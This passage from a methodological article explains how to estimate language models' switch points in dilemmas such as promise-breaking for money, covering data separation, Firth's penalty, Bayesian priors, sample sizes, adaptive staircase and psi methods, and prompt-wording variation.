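Separation is complete when the answers switch from all one way to all the other between two neighbouring levels. It is quasi-complete when the answers are mixed at the dividing level, as Claude's were at "moderate". In both cases no finite slope fits best. Separation also affected some of the bootstrap resamples.

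### Why a steeper curve always fits better

Suppose a model breaks its promise 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20 times at the five stakes levels of the promise example. A logistic curve centred between $100 and $1,000 gives these 100 answers the following probability:

| Slope | Probability of the observed answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

As the slope grows, the curve approaches a vertical step, and a step anywhere between $100 and $1,000 gives the answers a probability of 1. The estimated indifference point approaches $316 only because that is the midpoint of this range on the log scale. A step at $150 or $900 would fit the answers equally well.

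The arbitrary value at which fitting software stops can look like a real estimate. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey about visits to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it. The fitted coefficient for the fee in the statistics program R was 15.98, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. Someone reading only the p-value would conclude that paying the fee was unrelated to visiting.

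In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) found the same problem in basketball results. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games and the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17, but the standard test showed no evidence that the teams differed in ability, and R gave no warning.

In Keeling and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro both avoided the pain in all 400 answers on the verbal scale. Although the data are identical, the published coefficients have opposite signs, −1.56 and 0.96. The only indication that neither coefficient is meaningful is that the confidence intervals for both odds ratios run from zero to infinity.

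A researcher can check for separation by eye when there is only one stakes variable. If promise-breaking becomes more common as the stakes rise, a finite slope exists only when the model broke its promise at some amount and kept it at a larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers on the numeric scale barely meet this condition. The model avoided the pain 0, 0, 35 and 50 times at intensities 1 to 4, and every time after that except twice at intensity 5 and once at intensity 6. Without those three answers out of 500, the reported slope of 2.79 (ignoring its sign) would be infinite, while the switch point would only move from about 2.86 to 3.

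### One stray answer

Suppose the model breaks its promise once at $100, giving counts of 0, 0, 1, 20 and 20. A curve can pass through 5% at $100 however steep it is. Its log-odds there are ln(1/19), or −2.94, so a curve with slope *b* crosses 50% at 2.94/*b* log10 units above $100. The crossing point is $197 for a slope of 10, $140 for a slope of 20 and $107 for a slope of 100.

The estimate therefore approaches $100 as the slope grows. One changed answer moved it from $316 to an amount at which the model kept its promise 95% of the time. The profile likelihood interval runs from $100 to about $410, with the estimate at its lower end. The upper limit depends on the logistic shape, because a logistic curve that reaches 5% at $100 and nearly 100% at $1,000 has to cross 50% fairly early. If the changed answer was a lapse, the switch could be anywhere up to $1,000.

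The Spearman–Kärber estimate is much more stable, falling only from $316 to $282. But its standard error is 0.049 log10 units, which gives an interval of $226 to $351. This interval is far too narrow because the formula measures only how much the frequencies would vary in a repeated study, and frequencies of 5% and 100% vary little. The formula leaves out the uncertainty about where in the tenfold gap the model switches. If a model has a sharp cutoff at $800, repeated studies at these five levels would keep giving estimates near $300, and the interval would almost always miss the true cutoff.

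### Intervals of zero width

Resampling makes this worse. For the counts 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20, every nonparametric resample equals the original data, so the Spearman–Kärber bootstrap interval has zero width, with both ends at $316. A parametric bootstrap from a nearly vertical curve gives almost the same result.

The standard error of a single proportion is also zero when all 20 answers agree. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that a standard error of zero doesn't prove that the population has no variance.

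For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 broken promises out of 20, the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as exact but conservative, is 0% to 17%. Both are sensible error bars for the frequency at $100, but they don't show where between $100 and $1,000 the model's answers switch.

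The delta method can give almost any width, depending on where the software happens to stop. For the counts 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20:

| Slope where the software stops | Delta interval around $316 |
|---|---|
| 10 | within a factor of 2.4 |
| 20 | within a factor of 200 |
| 30 | within a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The top row is the most dangerous because an interval of $132 to $759 looks like an ordinary result.

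Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, published zero-width intervals from a parametric bootstrap. They asked 20 language models to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500, and fitted a four-parameter curve to each model's choices. Two of the parameters, called decisiveness for gains and for losses, act as slopes because they multiply the difference in value between the gambles inside a logistic function. The paper doesn't report indifference points. The researchers limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000 and drew 1,000 resamples from each fitted curve.

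For gambles with stated odds, the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's decisiveness about gains was [832, 832]. For GPT-5.1 it was [1000, 1000], which is the limit set for the optimiser. Five of the seven frontier models had zero-width intervals for both gains and losses. The human participants, whose choices varied more, had an interval of [7, 379] for gains.

A plausible explanation is that changing an already steep slope hardly affects the fit, so an optimiser that starts from the same place each time also stops at the same place. In that case, the interval describes the optimiser's behaviour, and the true slope could be much higher or lower.

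Five of the point estimates also lie outside their own intervals:

| Model | Parameter | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Decisiveness, gains | 815 | [951, 951] |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Decisiveness, losses | 857 | [1000, 1000] |
| GPT-5.1 | Risk preference | 0.87 | [1.28, 1.35] |
| GPT-5.1 | Probability weighting | 0.81 | [1.14, 1.22] |
| GPT-5.1 | Decisiveness, losses | 802 | [1000, 1000] |

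A percentile interval can exclude its estimate when the estimator is badly biased, but here two different sets of parameters seem to fit GPT-5.1's choices about equally well. The difference matters because a risk preference below 1 means risk aversion in this model and one above 1 means risk seeking. Ge and colleagues acknowledge problems with boundary fits and with parameters that the data can't determine, and advise reading the values qualitatively. Their main finding, a contrast between reasoning and conversational models, also appears in the raw choice frequencies and doesn't depend on these intervals.

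### The bracket

Separated answers reliably place the indifference point in the gap where the answers switched. For the counts 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20, this gap is $100 to $1,000. This method needs no fitted curve and assumes only that the true choice curve never falls as the stakes rise and that the answers are independent.

To see how often the bracket could be wrong, suppose the true curve crosses 50% between $100 and $1,000. Let *s* be the chance of a broken promise at $100, which is at most ½, and *t* the chance at $1,000, which is at least ½. Each level has *n* answers. Separated data can point to the wrong gap in two ways:

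- They point too low only if the model breaks its promise in every answer at both $100 and $1,000, which has probability (*st*)ⁿ.
- They point too high only if it keeps its promise in every answer at both, which has probability ((1 − *s*)(1 − *t*))ⁿ.

The answers at the other levels also have to fit the pattern, which can only lower these probabilities. A sum of *n*th powers of positive numbers is never larger than the *n*th power of their sum, so the total chance of pointing to the wrong gap is at most

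[*st* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*)]ⁿ = [½ − 2(½ − *s*)(*t* − ½)]ⁿ ≤ 2⁻ⁿ

The chance of an error is at most 6.3% with four answers per level and at most 3.1% with five, so five are enough for more than 95% confidence, however many levels there are. With 20 answers per level, the chance is below one in a million.

The bound applies to the error rate across all studies, including those with mixed answers, so the share of separated data sets that point to the right gap can be below 97%. If a model's curve is almost flat at 50%, separated answers are extremely rare, but at five levels they can separate in six equally likely ways (at the four gaps and the two ends), only one of which is right. The bracket is therefore safe as part of a plan that also reports what happens when the answers are mixed, but not for someone who searches hundreds of dilemmas and publishes only the separated ones.

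At temperature 0 the answers are not independent, so *n* is effectively 1 and the bound is only 50%. A researcher who gets unanimous answers should check the temperature before concluding that the model has a sharp cutoff. The assumption that the curve rises can also fail, for instance if the model responds oddly to a round number.

A researcher can still bracket the indifference point despite a stray answer by testing each level against a fair coin. Suppose the counts of broken promises are 0, 0, 1, 20 and 20, with the single one at $100. A fair coin would give one or none in 20 only about twice in 100,000 studies, so the indifference point is still above $100 and the bracket stays at $100 to $1,000. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the verbal pain scale, a fair coin would give 41 or more out of 50 about three times in a million. The model's indifference point therefore lies between "mild" and "moderate",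 although the original paper could not report one for it.

### More levels instead of more answers

Once each level has five unanimous answers, more answers at the same levels don't narrow the bracket and only show that the curve is steep. For the counts 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20, the profile likelihood interval for the slope starts at about 6.0 and has no upper limit. At a slope of 6, the stakes have to rise about fivefold for the probability of breaking the promise to go from 10% to 90%. With 200 unanimous answers per level instead of 20, the lower limit would rise to about 10.7, but the bracket would still be $100 to $1,000.

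The same 100 answers could locate the indifference point much more precisely if they were spread over more levels. Five answers at each of the original five levels would use 25, leaving 75 for 15 new levels evenly spaced on the log scale between $100 and $1,000. If the answers are still separated, the bracket shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.15. Choosing each new level based on earlier answers would take even fewer answers.

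If the answers at the new levels are mixed instead, the researcher may be able to fit an ordinary curve. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) makes the related point that, in survey data, more sampling removes separation only if the new outcomes overlap. A model with a slope of 20 and an indifference point of $316 breaks its promise about once in 22,000 answers at $100, but about once in nine at $250. Adding levels is therefore the best remedy when the researcher can still query the model.

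### Firth's penalty

When the data are already fixed, a common remedy is to penalize steep curves. The statistician David Firth proposed a penalty in 1993 to reduce the bias of small-sample estimates. It adds a term to the log-likelihood:

ℓ*(*a*, *b*) = ℓ(*a*, *b*) + ½ ln |I(*a*, *b*)|

Here |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much information the answers at these levels give about *a* and *b*. As the curve becomes nearly vertical, every answer becomes almost certain, so the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. The penalty eventually outweighs the improvement in fit. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the penalized estimate is always finite and that the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards 50%.

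In the separated promise data, the penalty has almost the same effect as adding half a broken promise and half a kept one at each of $100 and $1,000. The frequencies of broken promises become 0.5/21 and 20.5/21, or 2.4% and 97.6%. The slope is about 7.4 and the indifference point is $316. With one broken promise at $100, the slope is about 6.3 and the indifference point is $256, so that one answer no longer moves the estimate to the edge of the gap.

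Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, used this method on language models. They wrote 840 messages at four severity levels of depression or anxiety, the lowest with no symptoms, and recorded whether eight models referred the user to professional help. The models sometimes made no referrals at the lowest level, so ordinary logistic regression could give infinite estimates. With Firth's penalty, the researchers could still test whether referrals became more likely from one level to the next. All eight models referred users more often when a symptom was present, but not all responded to further increases in severity.

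Their intervals came from the profile of the penalized likelihood, which *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) says is the recommended choice with this penalty. Applied to the counts 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20, this method gives results that the answers alone do not support:

| Method | Indifference point | Slope | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | $100–$1,000 | no estimate | the curve never falls |
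| Profile likelihood | $100–$1,000 | 6.0 or more | logistic curve |
| Firth's penalty with profile interval | $177–$564 | 4.4–13 | logistic curve, and very steep slopes count as unlikely |

A model with a slope of 20 and an indifference point of $316 would produce these counts in 99.8% of studies, and each time the penalized interval for the slope would exclude the true value. If a model had a sharp cutoff at $150, the interval for the indifference point would also exclude the true value nearly every time. Kosmidis and Firth warn that, because penalized estimates are always finite, some true values are so extreme that the intervals never contain them, whatever the nominal confidence level.

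The penalty works well for Benson and colleagues' question of whether a rate changes between levels. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model treats some amount as a strict cutoff, because it rules out the steepest curves.

### Bayesian priors

Firth's penalty is equivalent to using a Bayesian prior called the Jeffreys prior, but researchers can choose other priors. Ridge regression, for example, uses a normal prior centred on zero for the slope, and a smaller standard deviation discourages steep curves more strongly. For the counts 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20, the best-fitting slope is 6.0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, 10.5 with 10, and 18.6 with 100. The indifference point stays near $316 in all three cases. Because the slope depends mainly on the prior here, a paper should report how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

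Rusch and colleagues list several priors that statisticians have proposed for separated data, including Cauchy and log-F. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) proposes another penalty and notes that an earlier, similar penalty shrinks the estimates by a different amount. Rusch and colleagues also mention the view that such methods don't really solve the inference problem. They make the estimate finite, but the data still contain no information about how steep the curve is beyond a certain point.

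A prior is easier to defend when it is based on evidence, such as the same model's slopes in similar dilemmas where its answers were mixed. For the indifference point, a cautious choice is to treat the curve as nearly vertical and all amounts within the bracket as equally likely on the log scale. The 95% credible interval is then $106 to $944, which is the bracket with 2.5% of its log width cut off each end.

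### Reading the answer-token probabilities

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking its promise at $100 will usually give the same twenty answers as a model with a one-in-a-billion chance. Token probabilities, which Miller suggests using for one-token answers, would show the difference if the provider reveals them.

Suppose the probability of the token for "break" is 0.001 at $100 and 0.999999 at $1,000. The log-odds are −6.9 and 13.8. With the dollar amount on a log scale, a straight line between them has a slope of 20.7 per tenfold increase and crosses zero one-third of the way across, at about $215. A query at $215 would show whether the log-odds there are close to zero. The researcher would need about 100,000 answers at $100 alone to measure the probability of 0.001 to within 10% by sampling.

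This remedy needs no penalty or prior, but it works only when the model answers in a single token without reasoning first. Keeling and colleagues' game would qualify, since it called for a single digit. The researcher also has to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same answer and decide how to treat the probability of a refusal. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final token applies only to that chain of reasoning. The researcher would then have to average over many chains, which brings back the sampling noise.

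### Indifference points beyond the tested range

Sometimes a model gives the same answer every time, at every level. If it keeps its promise in all 100 answers, its indifference point is above $10,000 or doesn't exist. If the true indifference point were below $10,000, the model would break its promise at that amount at least half the time, and the probability of *n* kept promises in a row would be at most 2⁻ⁿ. A result of "above $10,000" from five or more answers at the top level is therefore well supported, and the paper should report it as a bound.

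Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain in all 500 answers on Keeling and colleagues' numeric scale, even at an intensity of 1. They describe this as giving absolute priority to avoiding pain, regardless of intensity. The answers are equally consistent with an indifference point somewhere below 1. Gemini picked 3 every time in a control version that didn't mention pain, so it might have switched at an intensity of 0.1. LLaMA 3.1-405b picked 3 in all 400 answers on the verbal scale, even when the pain was "excruciating". Its indifference point, if it has one, is above the top of that scale.

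When all of a model's answers agree, they give only a bound on its indifference point. Such bounds should not be averaged as if they were measurements, as Mixtral's bounds were. Fitting a curve to the answers doesn't solve the problem, because the curve's slope and indifference point are then both arbitrary.

A researcher can raise the bound by assuming a slope. Twenty kept promises at $10,000 imply, with 95% confidence, that the model breaks its promise there less than 14% of the time. If its slope were 1.59, as in the original promise example, its indifference point would be above about $140,000. With a slope of 6, the bound would be only about $20,000. She can't tell from unanimous answers which slope is right, so she should report "above $10,000" unless she can test higher stakes.

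## How many answers are needed, and at which stakes

When a model's answers are mixed, the researcher can work out in advance how many answers she needs. The number depends mostly on how steep the model's choice curve is and on whether she wants to estimate the indifference point or the slope.

### What one answer is worth

In the promise example, the fitted chance that the model breaks the promise at $1 is 4%. A wide range of curves would predict that the model almost certainly keeps the promise at $1, so an answer there does little to distinguish between them. At $100 the model is equally likely to keep or break the promise, and even a small shift of the curve changes those odds noticeably.

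Statisticians measure this difference as Fisher information. Let *p* be the curve's probability of a broken promise, and let *y* be 1 if the model breaks it and 0 if not. The derivative of an answer's log-likelihood with respect to the log-odds is *y* − *p*. Its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is the information that one answer provides about the log-odds at its stakes level. This information is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half.

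Moving the indifference point *x₀* by one log10 unit changes the log-odds by *b*, and raising the slope by one changes them by x − x₀. The information on each is p(1 − p) times the square of that change:

- Indifference point: b²p(1 − p)
- Slope: (x − x₀)²p(1 − p)

| Stakes | p(1 − p) | Information on the indifference point | Information on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.154 |
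| $10 | 0.141 | 0.355 | 0.141 |
| $100 | 0.250 | 0.630 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0.141 | 0.355 | 0.141 |
| $10,000 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.154 |

The total information about the indifference point is the sum of the information from each answer. When the levels are symmetric around the indifference point, as here, the standard error is one divided by the square root of this total. Twenty answers per level give a total of 30.7 and a standard error of 0.18, the same as with the delta method.

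### Sample sizes for the promise example

Suppose the researcher wants the 95% interval to reach a factor of *F* either way. Then 1.96 standard errors must equal log₁₀F, and the total number of answers is

N = [1.96 / (b log₁₀F)]² / v

where *v* is the average of p(1 − p) over the answers. In the promise example *v* is 0.122, so a factor of 2 takes about 138 answers, or 28 per level. If she could put every answer at the indifference point, *v* would be 0.25 and about 68 would do. But she would have to know the indifference point already, and she would learn nothing about the slope.

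The number of answers needed rises quickly with precision, because it grows with the square of 1/log₁₀F. A factor of 1.25 takes about 1,330 answers over the five levels, nearly ten times as many as a factor of 2.

For the slope, let *r* be the margin of error as a share of *b*, and let *u* be the average of (x − x₀)²p(1 − p):

N = [1.96 / (rb)]² / u

Here *u* is 0.118, and a margin of 20% takes about 320 answers. The original 100 answers gave a margin of about 36%.

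These formulas need a slope, which usually comes from a pilot study and is uncertain. In the promise example, the interval for the slope ran from about 1.0 to 2.2. Precision of a factor of 2 would take about 100 answers at a slope of 2.2 and about 250 at 1.0. A cautious researcher plans for the lower slope, or collects answers in batches until the interval for the indifference point is narrow enough. The formulas also assume independent answers and a correct curve, so unusual responses at particular amounts would increase the number of answers needed in every case.

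### How the slope changes the numbers

With every answer at the indifference point, doubling the slope cuts the number needed to a quarter. With five fixed levels the saving is smaller, because a steeper curve leaves more of the levels where the answers are nearly unanimous. The table assumes an indifference point of $100 and the same five levels, except in the third column:

| Slope | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2, all answers at $100 | Factor of 1.25 | Slope within 20% |
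|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 346 | 265 | 3,340 | 485 |
| 1.59 | 138 | 68 | 1,330 | 320 |
| 3 | 68 | 19 | 660 | 485 |

Estimating the slope takes the fewest answers in the middle row. A gentle curve produces plenty of mixed answers, but the mix changes too little from level to level. When the curve is steep, almost the only mixed answers are at $100, and those don't help estimate the slope.

Tenfold gaps waste many answers when the curve is even steeper. For a model with a slope of 6 and an indifference point of $316, midway between two levels, the formula gives 65 answers if they are spread over the five levels, but only about five if they are all collected at $316. Large-sample formulas are rough guides at such small numbers, and many of these data sets would be separated. Even so, a researcher could save many answers by finding the right region first.

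### The best levels for each target

To estimate the indifference point alone, it is best to ask questions at that point. For the slope, answers further out have more leverage but vary less, so the best stakes are where the product (x − x₀)²p(1 − p) peaks. This happens at log-odds of about ±2.4, where the model breaks its promise 8% or 92% of the time. To estimate both the indifference point and the slope, the researcher can divide her answers equally between the 18% and 82% points, which minimizes their joint uncertainty.

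For the promise curve, these rules lead to the following designs:

| Design | Answers for a factor of 2 | Answers for the slope within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All at $100 (50%) | 68 | impossible |
| $11 and $940 (18% and 82%) | 116 | 278 |
| $3 and $3,250 (8% and 92%) | 221 | 219 |
| Five levels, $1 to $10,000 | 138 | 320 |

The ordinary five-level design needs less than a fifth more answers than the best pair of levels, but it is safer. A two-level study can't reveal a bad fit, because a curve with two free numbers passes exactly through any two rising proportions. It also depends on a good guess of the indifference point. If that point turned out to be $3,000, a researcher using $11 and $940 would need about 365 answers for a factor of 2, while one using the five levels would need about 180.

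The guess sometimes comes from theory. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In the trials with only gains or only losses, it drew half of the sure amounts from within 20% of the gamble's expected value (its average payoff), 30% from within 50%, and the rest from further away as easy checks on attention. Several models did switch near the expected value. In a second task, which was about buying stocks, most choices were almost deterministic, and the paper interpreted its estimates of loss aversion only where choices varied appreciably. When choices are almost deterministic, the curve is so steep that the levels have to be much closer together than the researcher might expect.

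### A few levels or many

Spreading the same number of answers over more levels barely changes the precision. If the researcher used 20 evenly spaced levels from $1 to $10,000 instead of five, she would need about 121 answers to estimate the indifference point within a factor of 2, and 334 for the slope. The indifference point takes slightly fewer answers than with five levels because a smaller share of them is at the lowest and highest levels.

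Psychophysicists have compared designs with different numbers of levels by simulating 10,000 yes-or-no experiments for each design. The levels covered the range over which the true curve went from 1% to 99% of its rise, and the fit also estimated a lapse rate at each end. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of the threshold was 0.014 for five levels and 0.013 for ten, in units of that range. For the width of the curve, the standard errors were 0.107 and 0.106.

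A third design placed one trial at each of 1,000 levels, over a range three times as wide. Its standard errors were larger, at 0.020 for the threshold and 0.131 for the width, because most of the trials fell where the curve was flat. But those trials reduced the standard error of each lapse rate from 0.014 to 0.008.

The simulation software placed the fixed levels using the true curve, which gave them an advantage they would lack in a real study. A researcher would have to spend part of her budget on a pilot study to get the same advantage.

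Language models may react oddly to particular amounts, which favours using more levels. Ten levels with 14 answers each would use the same 140 answers as five with 28, and an outlier would be easier to recognize among nine other levels than among four.

### Bisection and staircases

Adaptive methods choose each new level based on the answers so far. With people, the order of the questions can affect the answers, but a language model asked each question in a fresh conversation doesn't see the earlier ones. The main drawback is the wait, because the researcher can't send all her prompts at once.

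Bisection is the simplest way to choose the stakes. Suppose the model always keeps its promise at $1 and always breaks it at $10,000. The researcher asks five times at $100, the midpoint on the log scale. If the model breaks its promise every time, she continues between $1 and $100, and if it keeps its promise every time, she continues between $100 and $10,000. Each step halves the range on the log scale, so after six steps and 30 answers the top of the range is about 1.15 times the bottom, down from 10,000 times. At each step, she has at most a 3% chance of getting five unanimous answers that send her the wrong way.

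If the five answers are mixed, she has reached the gradual part of the curve and should switch to a method that fits a curve. If she followed the majority instead, bisection could discard the half that contains the indifference point and never return to it. For a model with a slope of 1.59 and an indifference point of $300, this would happen at $100 about 19% of the time, when three or more of the five answers break the promise.

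A staircase can recover from such mistakes. The researcher starts with one question at a high amount. After each answer, she lowers the stakes by one step if the model broke its promise and raises them by one step if it kept it. Most moves are downward above the indifference point and upward below it, so the stakes hover around the 50% point. She then fits a curve to all the answers, as she would with fixed levels. The likelihood has the same form because each level depends only on earlier answers.

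Making the steps unequal changes where a staircase settles. If each upward step is four times as large as each downward one, it settles around the stake at which the model breaks its promise 80% of the time, and reversing the ratio moves that to 20%. Running one staircase of each kind, starting from opposite ends of the range, therefore collects answers close to the 18% and 82% points, even if the researcher doesn't know in advance where those are. In the same psychophysical simulations, this pair was the best staircase design for yes-or-no tasks. Its estimates were unbiased with 300 or more trials for every step size tested, so a poor guess at the curve's width did little harm.

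Concentrating the answers too tightly around the threshold biases the slope estimate. QUEST, a popular method from 1983, keeps testing close to its current estimate of the threshold. In simulated detection tasks with 1,000 trials, its threshold estimates had about half the standard error of those from testing at five fixed levels. But its slope estimates were on average 84% too steep, compared with 6% for the fixed levels. Such a method is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a model has a strict cutoff.

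### The psi method

The vision scientists Kontsevich and Tyler proposed the psi method in 1999. It chooses each level by calculating which question would teach the most:

1. List many candidate curves, each with its own indifference point and slope, and give them all the same probability.
2. For each possible stakes level, work out how likely each answer is and how it would change the candidates' probabilities.
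3. Choose the level that leaves the least uncertainty on average.
4. Ask the question, multiply each candidate's probability by the chance it gave to the answer received, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
5. Repeat, and finally report the average indifference point, weighted by the probabilities.

Step 3 measures uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit when two candidates are equally likely and zero when only one remains. Suppose there are just two equally likely candidates, both with a slope of 1.59, and with indifference points of $10 and $1,000. At $100, the first gives an 83% chance of a broken promise and the second 17%. Either answer makes one candidate much more likely than the other, and 0.66 bits of uncertainty remain. At $1, the promise is likely to be kept under both candidates, and 0.93 bits remain on average, so the method asks at $100.

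The original version treats uncertainty about the slope as just as important as uncertainty about the indifference point. In Prins's variant, psi-marginal, the software adds up the probabilities of all candidates with the same indifference point, then asks about the slope only when the answer would also help to locate the indifference point. Psi-marginal suits a researcher who wants only the exchange rate, while the original version is better for studying how sharply a model switches.

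### Adaptive methods when the curve turns back

These methods usually assume that the curve never falls, but some models return to their original choice at high stakes. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They simulated a depth-perception task in which observers can stop seeing depth when the difference between the two eyes' images becomes too large, so performance rises with the stimulus and then drops back to guessing. They compared nine fixed levels with five Bayesian methods, using 60 to 120 trials and 2,000 runs for each true threshold.

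When the fitted curve could only rise, every method failed on these observers. The median bias was above 4,000%, and more trials hardly helped. The fixed levels failed too, so the main problem was the assumed curve, not the adaptive choice of levels.

Chopin and colleagues then added a parameter for how fast performance falls after its peak, and the median bias dropped below 5% for every method. Psi-marginal and a version of it that keeps refining its list of candidates did best. With 120 trials, the middle half of their estimates spanned about 15% of the true threshold. For observers whose curves only rose, allowing for a fall did not worsen these two methods' estimates at 120 trials.

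The finding supports allowing for a reversal in the fitted curve from the start, but the details don't apply to dilemmas. These simulated observers guessed right half the time, and the threshold was the 75% point. A model that reverses its choices may go from nearly always breaking its promise to nearly always keeping it, so the researcher would need a different formula and would have two crossings to report.

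Adaptive methods would also usually have a smaller advantage. For observers with rising curves, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels at 120 trials, and a fixed design would need about 13 times as many trials to match it. But the fixed levels were spread over a factor of 3,000, with no more than about 13 trials at each. In the promise example, even perfect placement would only halve the number of answers needed, from 138 to 68. Adaptive methods are most worthwhile when the curve is steep or the researcher has little idea where the switch will be.

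### Repetition counts in published studies

Studies of language models run each prompt anywhere from once to several hundred times. The number needed can vary greatly with the purpose.

Three answers can be enough to find the more common response. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority of all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases, three answers matched it in 95.1%, and ten in 97.8%. More answers are needed at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, three answers agreed with the majority of five 94.8% of the time.

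These figures are high because, for 68% of requests, all 20 of the model's answers had the same label. Near an indifference point, however, a majority label means little. At $100 in the promise example, either majority is equally likely however many answers the researcher collects. At $10, three answers give the right majority 92% of the time, but the label "keeps the promise" doesn't distinguish a 17% chance of breaking it from a 4% chance.

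Estimating a rate takes more answers. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared a typical safety benchmark's three answers per prompt with 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The estimated failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That may be enough for an average over many prompts, but for a single prompt with a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points after 20 answers and 3 after 50.

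Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, which would make the uncertainty look too small. This is a particular problem at temperature 0, where the remaining variation comes largely from rounding in the hardware. In Larsen's data, Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73% of requests at that temperature, while Qwen 2.5 7B did for 18%.

The largest count, 190 answers per prompt, has the weakest justification. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used it in *Expressing Social Emotions*, where they asked six models to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express an emotion. To choose the count, they collected 300 answers to one prompt and repeatedly drew two random samples of the same size from them. They compared each pair of samples with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than the other, and looked for the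 smallest size at which all 20 comparisons gave a p-value above 0.05. This was 190 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the average across models and personas.

This criterion is of little use for deciding how many answers are enough. Both samples come from the same 300 answers, so the test should find a "significant" difference about 5% of the time at any sample size. The probability that all 20 comparisons pass is therefore about 36%, whether the samples have 10 answers or 200. Still, 190 answers is a reasonable choice for describing a distribution of ratings, since the standard error of any rating's share is at most 3.6 percentage points. It is also close to the roughly 200 people per country in the human study that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for comparison.

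For an indifference point, the same counts have the following value if the researcher uses them at each of the five stakes levels and the slope is 1.59:

| Answers per level | Total | 95% interval for the indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | within a factor of about 8 |
| 20 | 100 | within a factor of 2.3 |
| 50 | 250 | within a factor of 1.7 |
| 100 | 500 | within a factor of 1.4 |
| 190 | 950 | within a factor of 1.3 |

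The top row is only a rough guide, because with three answers per level the data are often separated.

### Choosing the number by resampling a pilot study

Formulas become unwieldy when a study estimates several numbers at once from answers that come in groups. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* instead resampled an earlier data set with 60 simulated participants per model. It drew between 5 and 60 participants at random, or between 18 and 78 of each participant's choices, and recomputed the estimates each time. The spread of these estimates gave the standard error to expect at each sample size.

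Halving the participants from 60 to 30 raised the standard errors by a factor of about √2, as expected, but the errors were already small. Using 60 participants and the full number of trials would have reduced a typical parameter's standard error by only 0.5% of the parameter's value. The reduction would have been below 5% in 94% of cases. The largest, 15.9%, was for a choice parameter in one of the models whose choices fit the curves worst. The main study therefore used 30 participants per model.

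Unlike the criterion behind the 190 repetitions, this analysis measures the precision of the numbers the study reports. But it depends on the pilot data resembling the main study's data, and the pilot used an earlier version of the prompts. The paper states that the study did not test whether the variation was the same under the corrected wording.

Resampling is not a useful guide when the pilot answers are separated, because the resamples then hardly differ. In that case, the researcher should first add levels inside the bracket. If her claim is about the model rather than a single prompt, she should also divide her answers among several wordings.

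## Separating prompt wording from sampling noise

A researcher can measure how much the indifference point depends on prompt wording by dividing the answers she collects among several wordings. The best published data on this come from Cedro and colleagues, who measured one price with eleven prompts.

### One price, eleven prompts

Six language models, all since superseded, were told to make decisions on behalf of a user. In one scenario, the user could wait longer for an appointment and get part of its price back. In the others, the user could walk to a new address, go hungry while waiting for a food delivery, or accept an electric shock at some percentage of their pain tolerance. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No".

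To find a price, the researchers fixed the inconvenience, for example at 60 minutes, and offered 100 different rewards five times each. They fitted a logistic curve to the 500 answers and refitted it to 2,000 bootstrap samples to get a standard error. These standard errors don't account for the models' rejections of round-number rewards, which were clearest in DeepSeek-V3's decisions about appointments and Llama 3.3's decisions about food.

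The researchers then changed the appointment prompt in ten ways. Three of the new versions were translations. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices for an hour's wait in the original prompt and the seven other English versions:

| Version | Price |
|---|---|
| Appointment with a lawyer | €12.60 ± 0.8 |
| Original | €11.09 ± 0.7 |
| Reasons before answering | €10.50 ± 0.7 |
| Female user | €8.87 ± 0.6 |
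| Male user | €8.57 ± 0.6 |
| Appointment with a general practitioner | €7.95 ± 0.5 |
| Request in the first person | €6.74 ± 0.4 |
| Appointment with a hairdresser | €6.51 ± 0.4 |

The natural logarithms of these prices have a standard deviation of 0.235, which means that the versions differ by about 23%. The bootstrap error of each price is only about 6%. (Natural logs are convenient here because small differences read as percentages. Dividing by 2.3 converts them to the log10 units used so far.)

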